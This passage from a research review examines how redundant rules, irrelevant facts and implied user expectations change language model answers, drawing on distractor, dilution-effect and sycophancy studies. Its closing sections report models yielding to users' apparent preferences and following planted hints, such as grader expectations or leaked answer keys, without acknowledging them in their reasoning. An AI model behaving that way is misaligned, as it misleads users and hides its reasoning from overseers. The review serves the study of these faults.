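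The additional refusals resemble the error in the running example. A rule about harm leads the model to reject a harmless request, much as a rule about mistakes might lead it to reject a correct sum. However, the figures give no evidence that the model interpreted the rule as a sign that the developer suspected this user. It may have become more cautious with everyone.

To separate the two effects, researchers have to test the same reminder on requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer. They have mostly tested *self-reminders*, which encourage a model to follow its safety instructions, on jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Such tests can't detect unnecessary refusals, because the model should refuse every request in them. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) instead pairs misconduct requests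 with benign requests from the same scientific scenarios. The same design would work for arithmetic. If a reminder made an assistant reject more wrong sums but no more correct ones, it would be improving the assistant's checking, whereas more rejections of both would mean only that the assistant had become readier to say "no".

### Repetition and capitals

Repeating an instruction can make a model follow it more completely. *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026) reports that adding a second copy removed 30.2% of the remaining failures to follow a requested procedure. The accuracy of the final answers didn't change overall. The first copy had most of the effect, and the benefit of later copies depended on their position in the prompt.

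In another test, a separate program edited the model's reasoning as the model produced it. Adding a second copy of the instruction at the end of the prompt raised the success rate from 84.2% to 97.1% of 1,000 cases. The study's proposed explanation is that when the model follows the procedure more closely, the editing program finds more places to make repairs. Although the second copy only repeated the first, it wasn't telling the model to do what it would have done anyway, because the model hadn't been following the first copy reliably.

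*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that repeating the whole prompt improved the accuracy of all seven models tested when they answered without reasoning first. On one custom task, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.33% to 97.33%. Adding full stops until the prompt was equally long didn't help, so the extra length wasn't the cause. Repeating the whole prompt doesn't single out any rule, so it is hard to see how a model could take the repetition as a hint about a particular answer. Repetition can evidently change answers a great deal for other reasons.

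Capitals have a less consistent effect on answers. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) changed the letter case, but not the wording, of the part of a text that contained the answer to a question. They measured the models' attention, the set of weights that determines how much each part of the text contributes to the processing of the others. All the text-only models that don't reason before answering gave more attention to the answer when it was in capitals and the surrounding text was in lower case, but their accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. In models that reason first, the reasoning weakened the effect.

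The models were fairly small, and the researchers capitalised answers rather than rules. The result is still relevant because capitalising the correct answer should be the most helpful use of capitals, and it didn't reliably help. Writing "point out EVERY mistake" could similarly make the model give more weight to "every" without changing its verdict on 17 × 6.

### Naming what the model should avoid

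A user worried that the assistant might reject correct sums could add "Do not invent mistakes." But some evidence suggests that naming an unwanted behaviour can encourage it.

*Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (Yu, Mathew and Wang, 2026) describes a system that drafts bids for public contracts. Its answers often began by restating the customer's requirement. The researchers first had the model test its opening sentence by deleting everything that came from the requirement, then rewrite the sentence if nothing specific was left. Satisfactory answers rose from 5 to 27 out of 40. The final prompt also described two remaining forms of the fault, with an example of each. Of the 26 faults that still occurred, 25 took one of those two forms.

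Yu and colleagues conclude that naming a construction concentrates the faults in it. But the prompt named those two forms because they were still causing trouble, so it isn't surprising that they made up most of the remaining faults. To know whether naming them made matters worse, we would need to count the faults from the same prompt without the names.

Their other examples are more suggestive. Over successive attempts to ban one adjective, the model's use of it rose from 11 occurrences to 18 and then 29. In another case, notes telling the model to remove a term used that term five times, and the model responded by writing that the product worked without the thing it named, which the customer had never asked about. An assistant that answered "Yes, it's right, and I haven't invented any mistakes" would be doing something similar. The study used one open model that didn't reason before answering,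 and the researchers often changed several parts of the system at once, so these counts can't establish that the ban caused the increase.

More controlled work has studied single forbidden words. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) uses 2,500 prompts such as one that asks for the capital of France but forbids the word "Paris". Models often produce the forbidden word anyway. The prohibition lowered the word's probability much more when a model obeyed than when it failed, and in some failures it didn't lower it at all. The paper doesn't claim that this applies to every model. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found that a forbidden idea becomes more prominent immediately after the instruction to avoid it. Long or related text after the instruction made this worse, but repeating the instruction helped the model avoid the idea.

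Recent models can follow a simple prohibition very well. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted the em dashes that models use per 1,000 words under three conditions. The second condition banned Markdown, a set of symbols for headings, bold text and lists, and the third also banned em dashes:

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 8.46 | 0.75 | 8.66 | 11.51 |
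| Markdown banned | 0.19 | 0.15 | 4.75 | 8.20 |
| Markdown and em dashes banned | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.57 | 3.86 |

Naming the em dash reduced its use in all four models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had almost stopped using em dashes by the third condition, so the ban was nearly redundant for them, but it still didn't increase their use.

In the second condition, Claude Opus 4.6 was told only to avoid Markdown, yet it nearly stopped using em dashes, which aren't part of Markdown. The model may have treated the ban as a sign that the user wanted plainer prose in general. Or it may have learned that em dashes and heavy formatting tend to occur together, which would explain the change without any inference about the user. Either way, a rule can change behaviour that its words don't cover. A rule about mistakes would have to do the same to affect the verdict on a correct sum.

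### Rules that the model had already satisfied

In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) report the experiment that comes closest to testing a redundant rule. They gave 21 models mathematics problems, programming problems and questions that require combining several facts, and kept only the problems that a model had solved. From each correct solution they derived five constraints that it already satisfied, covering its method, length, style, structure and keywords. They then added these constraints to the problem and counted how often the model still solved it.

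Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, solving 91.4% of its problems again on average, with 96.7% in mathematics and 85.0% on the questions that combine facts. GPT-4.1 mini solved 94.3% of its mathematics problems again but only 50.8% of its programming problems. Telling a model to put the correct solution first and the constraints second didn't prevent the losses.

Some of the loss comes from changing the prompt at all, rather than from the rules. Qi and colleagues included only problems that a model had solved the first time, so any change to the prompt could lower the score but not raise it. They checked for this effect in six models by rewording the mathematics problems to make them as long as the versions with constraints. Rewording alone lowered scores by 2 to 7 percentage points, and the constraints lowered them by 9 to 14. They call the effect of rewording negligible, but in four of the six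 models it was about half the size of the total loss. They did not run this check on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its small loss in mathematics could come mostly from the changed wording.

The constraints also differ in how redundant they are. A solution may happen to contain 143 words, but the model would not reliably produce that length again, so a rule to write exactly 143 words makes it start counting. A rule to use the method the model already chose adds much less work. When the researchers gave smaller models one constraint at a time, the models solved 77.2% of the problems again with a length constraint, compared with 84.1% for method and 85.0% for structure. This suggests that part of the loss comes from the effort of meeting the rule, though even the least demanding rules were associated with some loss.

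The researchers examined 50 failures by hand and found two main kinds. In some, the model reasoned incorrectly. In others, it found the right solution but left out something the answer required, such as the units. Models also gave more attention to the constraints when they failed than when they succeeded. This fits the salience account, but the extra attention could be a result of the model's difficulties rather than their cause.

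New requirements can also lower accuracy. In *SciMIF* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 generally answered scientific questions less accurately when given additional instructions. Those instructions required something the models wouldn't otherwise have done, so some loss is understandable.

Only a few of these results involve a truly redundant rule. Qi and colleagues' constraints on method and structure come closest in a controlled experiment. The others are Anthropic's reports about formatting instructions for Claude Fable 5.1, the "if in doubt" instruction for Claude Opus 4.6 and the repeated tool instructions in Claude Code. The ban on em dashes was nearly redundant for two models, and the safety instructions were redundant for most requests but not for those where they helped. The remaining rules settled a conflict, corrected a fault or asked for something new. The redundant rules were all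 about how to work or write. A rule to solve a problem with two equations, for example, doesn't favour any particular number as the solution, so a wrong answer after such a rule is unlikely to come from guessing what the user expected.

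## Irrelevant and redundant prompt content as a distractor

A listener who assumes that people mention things for a reason will look for a use for every detail, even irrelevant ones. If language models process prompts the same way, they should misuse irrelevant facts as well as redundant rules. Researchers have tested irrelevant facts much more thoroughly, mostly by adding them to arithmetic problems. An added fact is a distractor if it changes the model's answer but is irrelevant to the correct one.

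Extra text can be irrelevant, redundant or misleading, and the differences matter here. A user who asks whether 17 × 6 = 102 is right could add any of these sentences:

| Kind of addition | Example | What a reader looking for a purpose might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | "There are five shorter sums on the same page." | The number five belongs in the calculation |
| Redundant | "Remember, you must point out every mistake." | The user suspects a mistake |
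| Misleading | "My calculator gives 112." | The sum is wrong |

Taken literally, only the sentence about the calculator is evidence that the sum is wrong. If a model accepts that sentence as true, it has relied on a bad source, which is a different mistake from inventing a purpose for a detail.

### Extra facts in school arithmetic

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 school arithmetic problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve and created 58,052 variants, each with one irrelevant sentence added. The added sentences differed in whether they were on the problem's topic, whether they mentioned someone connected with its characters, and whether their numbers were similar in size to those in the problem. The researchers tested two OpenAI models, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, on 4,000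 of these variants. The last column of the table gives the results when the prompt also told the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information.

| Model and method | Original problems | With an irrelevant sentence | With the sentence and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, one example solved step by step | 95.0% | 72.4% | 77.8% |
| code-davinci-002, one example split into smaller questions | 94.0% | 77.5% | 80.6% |
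| code-davinci-002, one example solved by a short program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 56.7% |
| code-davinci-002, no example, told to think step by step | 44.0% | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| text-davinci-003, one example solved step by step | 80.0% | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| text-davinci-003, one example split into smaller questions | 81.0% | 76.3% | 76.7% |

With the step-by-step example, code-davinci-002 correctly solved every version it received for only 6 of the 100 problems. Part of the loss may come from making any change to the text, as in the experiment by Qi and colleagues on rules that a model had already satisfied, but that is unlikely to explain drops of this size.

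A year later, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made the extra information look more useful in *GSM-Symbolic*. In their best-known problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question is how many kiwis he has. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

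The researchers called this set GSM-NoOp because the added clauses require no operation. They compared it with problems made from the same 100 templates, with different names and numbers but no added clause. Every prompt included eight solved examples.

| Model | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
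| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

The two o1 models, which reason at length before answering, did best but still lost 15 and 28 points.

### Why the models used the extra facts

School problems rarely contain information that the solution doesn't need. Someone who has practised on thousands of them could reasonably expect the five small kiwis to matter, and a model trained on them could learn the same expectation. In that sense, the model would be assuming that the clause was relevant, as Grice's maxim of Relation predicts. But it could instead learn only that numbers in such problems are usually used in the calculation, with no assumption about why they were included. Mirzadeh and colleagues favour this simpler kind of explanation. They suggest that models turn statements into operations that resemble those in their training data,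 and report that models commonly treat a "discount" as a multiplication whatever the context.

The wording of some problems makes the mistake more understandable. In one, the task is to work out how much Liam should pay now for school supplies, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The listed prices are current, so he owes $291, but o1-preview reduced them by 10% and answered $261.90. The word "assuming" normally introduces something the reader should use, so a person in an exam might well make the same mistake. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made some children and adults worse at solving problems.

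Other errors are hard to explain by an assumption of relevance. In one of the problems from Shi and colleagues, Maria uses a bar of soap every two months and pays $8 for each, and her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. Maria needs six bars a year, which cost $48. One method took the neighbour's ten months as the life of Maria's soap and answered $960. The step-by-step method solved the problem correctly without the sentence about the neighbour, but when that sentence was included, it multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96. It never used the neighbour's number, so the error can't have come from treating that number as part of the problem.

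Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found a similar split. They generated problems from diagrams of the reasoning steps, so they could control exactly where the distractors went. Irrelevant facts affected both which steps the models took and how accurately they did the arithmetic. An assumption that every fact has a use might lead a model to take an unnecessary step, but it wouldn't explain a multiplication error.

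Text can affect a model's output even when nobody could have meant anything by it. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) tested how models complete factual sentences after various kinds of text. In every model except the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, irrelevant sentences and random tokens slightly lowered the score of the correct word. Related sentences sometimes helped. For example, a sentence about the language of Russia made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to complete a sentence about the language of Argentina with "Spanish". Without it, the model's top suggestions had included "love" and "football".

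Subject matter also had a large effect on the arithmetic problems. With the step-by-step method, code-davinci-002 solved 63.1% of problems with an on-topic distractor and 80.7% of those with an off-topic one, such as somebody's shoe size. Either explanation could account for this, since an on-topic sentence is easier to imagine a purpose for and also shares more words with the rest of the problem.

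If models misuse irrelevant facts because they assume the questioner includes only relevant ones, they should stop once they see that this questioner often includes useless details. Mirzadeh and colleagues filled the prompt with eight solved problems containing extra clauses that the solutions didn't use. Llama 3 8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. In Shi and colleagues' test, a single example of this kind raised code-davinci-002's step-by-step accuracy from 72.4% to 76.8%. Neither result suggests that the models had learned to expect useless details from this questioner.

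*DIMSUM* (2025) gives a more encouraging example for the relevance explanation. It describes a method that adds an outline of how the statements in a problem relate to one another. For the kiwi problem, the outline marks the clause about smaller kiwis as background to Sunday's picking. With this outline, all the Llama models tested answered correctly, including the old Llama 2 13B. They could evidently do the sum once the clause's role was clear, though this is only one problem, and the outline also restates the question as asking for the total number of kiwis.

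### Telling a model to ignore irrelevant information

The instruction to ignore irrelevant information helped in every row of the first results table, but it recovered only 8% to 25% of the loss. The sentence before it in the prompt, "Solve grade school math problems", made no significant difference on its own.

Taking a majority vote over 20 answers raised code-davinci-002's step-by-step accuracy on the altered problems from 72.4% to 88.1%, and at least one of the 20 answers was correct for 99.7% of the problems. The model therefore used the extra sentence in some attempts and ignored it in others.

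Shi and colleagues also tested the instruction on ordinary problems from the same source, with no irrelevant sentence added. The instruction is nearly redundant here, because there is normally nothing to ignore. A model that took it as a hint might treat a fact it needed as a decoy and leave it out. Accuracy changed from 60.3% to 58.8% with the step-by-step example, from 59.8% to 60.3% with the smaller questions, and from 59.8% to 61.1% with the program. The researchers saw no drop in these figures, and there is no sign of a model searching for decoys.

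This experiment is one of the closest to the reminder about mistakes, and it is mild evidence against the idea that models read such rules as hints. However, the instruction came at the top of the prompt, before the solved example, where a careful reader would treat it as boilerplate. The models were also much older than those that have since drawn inferences from emphatic, redundant remarks.

### How newer models cope

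Reasoning before answering reduces the damage from distractors but hasn't eliminated it in the models tested so far. *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on problems in Bangla and found that those built for reasoning lost between 14.2 and 19.9 percentage points when the problems contained distractors. Ordinary models given five solved examples lost up to 40.7 points. The largest loss was for the small Qwen 2.5 3B, which fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems. The reasoning models wrote about five times as much text per problem. Facts about another person or object caused the most errors, which suggests that models lost track of whose quantities they were adding.

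*BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% with two distractors. These models are larger, but they too are no longer at the frontier. Nobody seems to have published GSM-NoOp results for the leading models of 2026, so we can't assume that they still subtract the small kiwis. The language could also matter, since a model that is less fluent in Bangla than in English may be worse at separating the relevant facts from the rest.

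Outside arithmetic, the pattern is less regular. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) tested three OpenAI models on legal questions with filler sentences placed around or between the facts. The filler changed which model performed best, and the same change to a prompt sometimes improved one model's performance and worsened another's. If the models shared a habit of treating every sentence as purposeful, the results should have been more uniform.

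Yang and colleagues found that training models on problems with strong distractors improved performance, including on problems unlike those in the training set. This would make sense if models are distracted because they expect every stated fact to matter, since the training problems contain many facts that don't. But the training could also make a model better at selecting the right facts. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), a small reasoning model gave much more attention to the distractor when it got a problem wrong, which fits either explanation.

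### Misleading additions and pure repetition

*MedDialBench* (2026) shows why results for misleading text need separate treatment. Five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, questioned simulated patients and made a diagnosis. When patients fabricated information, accuracy fell by 22.4 percentage points, although the models still collected nearly as much of the relevant information. Accuracy fell by 9.9 points when patients withheld information, and it did not fall when they expressed themselves badly but gave the same information. A doctor who believed a false symptom could make the same misdiagnosis, so the 22.4-point drop is not evidence that models look for hidden purposes.

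Repetition, by contrast, adds no facts. *Think Fast* (2026) includes a test in which the prompt repeats the question and the models must answer without writing out any reasoning. The table shows the scores on causal reasoning questions and how many percentage points they changed after different numbers of repeats. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Model | No repeats | 1 repeat | 10 repeats | 50 repeats |
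|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.1% | −3.6* | −3.7* | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.3% | +3.5 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 30.8% | +8.0* | +2.8 | −8.5* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | +0.7 | +12.1* | +20.3* |

Pure repetition can thus help one model and harm another, and it did both to Claude Opus 4.1, depending on the number of copies. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o's score moved by less than one point however often the question appeared. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose by 20 points, so it probably did not react like a person who hears the same question 50 times and suspects that the obvious answer is wrong. That reaction should have lowered its score wherever the obvious answer was right. Extra copies may give a model more chance to process the question before answering.

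These experiments repeat a question rather than a rule. Testing a repeated rule would require a control like the reworded problems that Qi and colleagues used, and *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) shows why. Six of eight models gave more biased answers after an earlier message from a user who showed some bias than when they received the question alone. Most of this increase came from having any earlier message at all, since even a neutral one had an effect, though that effect was smaller in more capable models. An experiment that compares a prompt containing a reminder with a prompt without one could therefore mistake the effect of any extra sentence for the effect of the reminder.

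### Useless details in human judgement

Irrelevant information also affects people's judgements, even when no calculation is involved. In 1981 Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described the dilution effect, in which useless details weaken the influence of useful ones on a judgement. Someone with good evidence that a person will behave in a certain way becomes less confident after learning a few unrelated facts.

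The effect extends beyond predictions. Across four studies with 2,535 participants, *The moral dilution effect* found that people judged both good and bad actors less extremely when the descriptions contained irrelevant details. Meyvis and Janiszewski (2002), in *Consumers' Beliefs about Product Benefits*, found that irrelevant information about a product weakened consumers' belief that it would deliver a benefit.

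One explanation is that participants treat the experiment like a conversation, assume that the experimenter chose every detail for a reason, and so give weight to details they would otherwise have ignored. An assistant might find a message in a redundant rule by the same reasoning. Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger tested this explanation in 1996, and Igou and Bless later reported strong support for it in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005). Before a scenario about sales, they warned half of their participants that some of the information might not be relevant to the task. Useless details diluted people's judgements only in the half that received no warning.

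Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed their data and found weak support at best. He also pointed out that dilution occurs outside the laboratory, often with useless information that no particular person supplied. Auditors show it too, even though they must consider that a client may be deceiving them. Igou's reply (2007) defended the original study, and Kemmelmeier answered that a meta-analysis and new data supported his position.

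An older experiment by Shanteau (1975) is difficult to explain by conversational norms. One box contained 70% white beads and 30% red, and another the reverse. After seeing two white beads drawn from an unknown box, participants put the probability that it was the mostly white one at 69.3% on average. The next two beads were one white and one red, which cancel out, but the average fell to 64.0%. After another such pair, it fell to 60.6%. If both boxes were equally likely at the start, the correct probability is about 84% throughout. Nobody had chosen the beads to convey anything, although being asked for a new estimate after each pair might have led people to think they should change it.

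Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, tried to remove the experimenter's influence by having witnesses supply the details. Participants read about a man accused of a fatal assault in Paris. Some then learned only that he had threatened the victim, and others also learned that he walked with long strides and wore bright clothes. When witnesses supplied the information, the threats alone raised the average estimate of guilt by about seven points, while the threats and the useless details together lowered it by about one. The researchers concluded that the effect is not conversational. That conclusion is a little too strong, because participants could still have assumed that a court summary would mention bright clothes only if they mattered.

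In their second study, participants estimated how a jury would react. Useless details lowered the estimate of guilt when an unreliable witness gave them, but not when a reliable one did. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the conversational explanation, which predicts that a reliable speaker's details should matter more. Whenever the reliable witness supplied the useless details, the unreliable one supplied the threats. Hearing the threats from an unreliable witness had already lowered the estimate of guilt, which left very little for the details to dilute.

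The main alternative explanation, which Peters and Rothbart argue for in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, is that extra details make a person seem a poorer fit for the category on which the prediction rests. A threatening man in bright clothes may look less like most people's idea of a murderer. Details that suit the category can remove or reverse the effect, which is hard to explain if people merely assume that every detail is relevant. Meyvis and Janiszewski also found that dilution persisted after people had acknowledged that the information was irrelevant, so an assumption of relevance can't be the whole explanation for them.

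Conversation may still contribute. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) found more dilution among people who were accountable for their predictions, perhaps because they tried harder to find a use for everything they had read. Reasoning models seem to differ, since extra effort in arithmetic made them less vulnerable to useless facts.

Dilution would make the assistant checking 17 × 6 less confident in its "yes". This would explain hedging without assuming that the assistant guesses what the user expects, but it wouldn't explain a confident "no".

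No published study appears to have tested language models for dilution while varying whether they have reason to think the details were chosen deliberately. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) examines a closely related question about moral judgements, but it studies the distractors rather than the models' assumptions about who supplied them. The closest match to Igou and Bless's manipulation is the instruction Shi and colleagues gave their models, which also warns that some of the information may be irrelevant. The warning reportedly eliminated the effect in people, while the models regained at most a quarter of the accuracy they had lost. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but if the models had been distracted mainly because they assumed every sentence was relevant, the instruction should have helped them much more.

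## How a guessed expectation changes the answer

The assistant may conclude from the reminder that the user suspects a mistake in 17 × 6 = 102. This guess does harm only if the assistant is also sycophantic, meaning that it tends to give the answer a user seems to want instead of the correct one.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, provide evidence that a model can recognise a user's preference without following it. They gave 15 open-weight (freely downloadable) models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt also contained either a summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails and browser history, from which the model had to infer them. When the researchers asked 11 of the models which side the material favoured, each was right more than 80%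 of the time. When answering the questions themselves, the 15 models took the user's side in only 43% to 58% of the cases counted, depending on how the prompt conveyed the preference. These figures overstate the preference's influence, because each question had two sides and some answers would have matched the user's by chance.

Models can also guess an expected answer when the user has stated no opinion. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) asked models which answer to a partisan survey question "the person asking this question wants to hear". They named the Democrat-leaning answer 87% of the time when the prompt described the person as a progressive Democrat and 19% of the time when it described a conservative Republican. With a default prompt that didn't describe the person, they named it nearly as often as for the progressive Democrat. But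 the question asked for a guess, so the result doesn't show that models make one unprompted.

### Why training can reward the expected answer

Preference training often uses a second model, the preference model, which learns to predict which responses people will choose. The language model then learns to produce responses that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to choose responses that agree with them, agreement will raise the score.

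Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this tendency in 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset that Anthropic used for training. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

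Here φ is 1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does. The weight α measures how much the feature matters, and σ converts the total into a probability. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs consistently had one of the strongest effects, but people also favoured truthful responses.

The analysis by Sharma and colleagues doesn't show whether agreeing with an implied belief earns a reward. It had separate features for stated and implied beliefs, but the two were too entangled to estimate reliably on their own, so the researchers reported only a combined effect.

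Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. This may be partly because it favors fuller answers, since it usually scored the correction higher when the correction included an explanation. For the hardest misconceptions, though, it still scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time. When they used this model to select or train responses, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Some sycophancy was present before this stage of training began.

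Later work further weakens the case that preference data causes sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues drew their pairs from. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that preference data is not consistently more sycophantic than the example responses used for instruction tuning. Preference training may well teach some models to favour the expected answer, but it is unlikely to be the only cause.

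### Implied and stated expectations

In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) compared how 106 models, some released as recently as October 2026, responded to hinted and stated preferences. The prompts were about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and the models could answer only yes or no. Parikh tested both options for each decision, so a model's own preference for one cancelled out.

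| Wording | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% |
| "Luna is the better choice, right?" | 41% |
| "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" | 68% |
| "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" | About 72% |

Stating the decision raised agreement by 24 points, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. Adding "right?" implies the same preference but lowered agreement by seven points. It tended to raise agreement in older models but often lowered it in newer ones. In GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, "right?" lowered agreement by 28 points, while "I've settled on" raised it by 48.

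Parikh argues that a model responding to the implied preference would treat the two wordings alike, so the resistant models must be reacting to the form of the question. This reasonably challenges the idea that models act on what they infer about the speaker. However, a speaker who adds "right?" asks for confirmation more directly than one who makes a statement, and a model might respond to that difference. Parikh accepts that the experiment can't distinguish a learned reaction to the wording from a judgement that happens to coincide with it.

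The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. The corresponding "right?" question drew 17 points less agreement than "Should I go with Luna?", which drew 71%. When the prompt named both cats, the average difference was only about one point. A study of reminders could likewise reach different conclusions depending on the wording of its control prompt.

Parikh also tested four openly documented models at different stages of training. Later training increased agreement with a stated decision in all four, and none learned to resist "right?". In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect grew from 19 to 42 points during the stage that trains directly on preferred and rejected responses.

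In Gema and colleagues' experiment, implied preferences had nearly as much influence as stated ones. Answers matched the user's side most often (58%) when the user's message plainly summarized their views, and least often (43%) when the model had to infer those views from raw material returned by a tool. Part of that 15-point difference comes from where the information appeared. An implied expectation can therefore have almost the same effect as a stated one, or the opposite effect, and neither study gives a figure that would apply to a reminder.

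Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how closely a model's support for a claim follows the belief that the user's wording suggests. Language models acting as judges estimated both as probabilities, *v* for the user and *c* for the response. For each claim, the researchers fitted a line:

logit(*c*) = α + β × logit(*v*)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and the score is the average β multiplied by 100. Suppose a model gives a claim a 50% probability when the user seems neutral. If the user's wording then suggests 90% confidence, a model with a score of 28 would raise its probability to about 65%, and a model with a score of 70 would raise it to about 82%.

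| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | +17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 |

The instructions assign a task based on an assumption. For example, a doctor says that a patient's symptoms clearly indicate no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. The researchers counted only instructions where it mattered whether the assumption was true. All 18 models they tested followed the user's apparent belief more closely when given instructions than in conversation. "List the mistakes in 17 × 6 = 102" might be more likely to mislead a model than a reminder followed by a question, because the task itself is based on the assumption that there are mistakes.

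The models' ranking is more reliable than their scores. Two language models wrote the conversational prompts, and every model tested scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts from one than on prompts from the other. The claims were also about topics such as the effect of social media on teenagers' mental health, which leave much more room for doubt than a multiplication does.

### Hints planted in the prompt

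To test whether a model reports a hint's influence, researchers ask it the same question with and without a hint that favours a wrong answer. If the hint changes the answer to the wrong one, they check whether the reasoning trace, the text the model writes before it answers, acknowledges the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues established this method in 2023 with features such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features influenced models that never mentioned them in their explanations.

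Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then used the same six kinds, with more explicit wording, on 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions:

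| Hint | Answers that moved to the hinted option | Moved answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes it is correct | 34% | 53.9% |
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 11% | 35.5% |
| Tags in the prompt give it as the answer key | 26% | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system expects it | 47% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained it from the answer key without permission | 54% | 79.4% |
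| It is always listed first | 3% | Not included |

The middle column is Young's count of changed answers divided by the 5,976 attempts with each kind of hint. Young ranks the professor above the grading system in the text, which doesn't match these counts. Depending on the model, answers changed in an average of 20.2% to 44.6% of attempts, and the model acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases.

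The measured rate at which models acknowledge hints depends heavily on the method. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge's criteria broader. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) reported 59% for R1 and 7% for a DeepSeek model without the same training in reasoning. All three studies found that hints sometimes influenced answers without being mentioned in the reasoning, but none gives a general rate at which models conceal hints.

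Most of these hints include an answer, but "You must point out every mistake" only suggests one. A reminder like this would probably change fewer answers, especially when the model can check the sum itself.

### What a silent reasoning trace leaves open

Gema and colleagues' experiment is closer to the reminder, because some of their models had to infer what the user wanted. They checked whether the reasoning stated an intention to tailor the answer to the user's preference, a stricter requirement than mentioning the preference. All 15 models stated this intention less often when the preference was implied than when it was stated. The share of answers that followed a preference without saying so was about five percentage points higher for implied preferences. Raw material can be harder to interpret than a summary, but the difference in disclosure remained when Gema and colleagues compared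 material that models rated as equally clear.

A reminder can affect a model's answer even if the reasoning trace never mentions it. The trace might contain only a check of the sum and a complaint about missing working, even if the model wouldn't have complained without the reminder. A trace that does mention the reminder doesn't prove that it changed the answer, since a model can consider the user's suspicion and reject it. To detect the effect, researchers have to compare answers with and without the reminder over many attempts.

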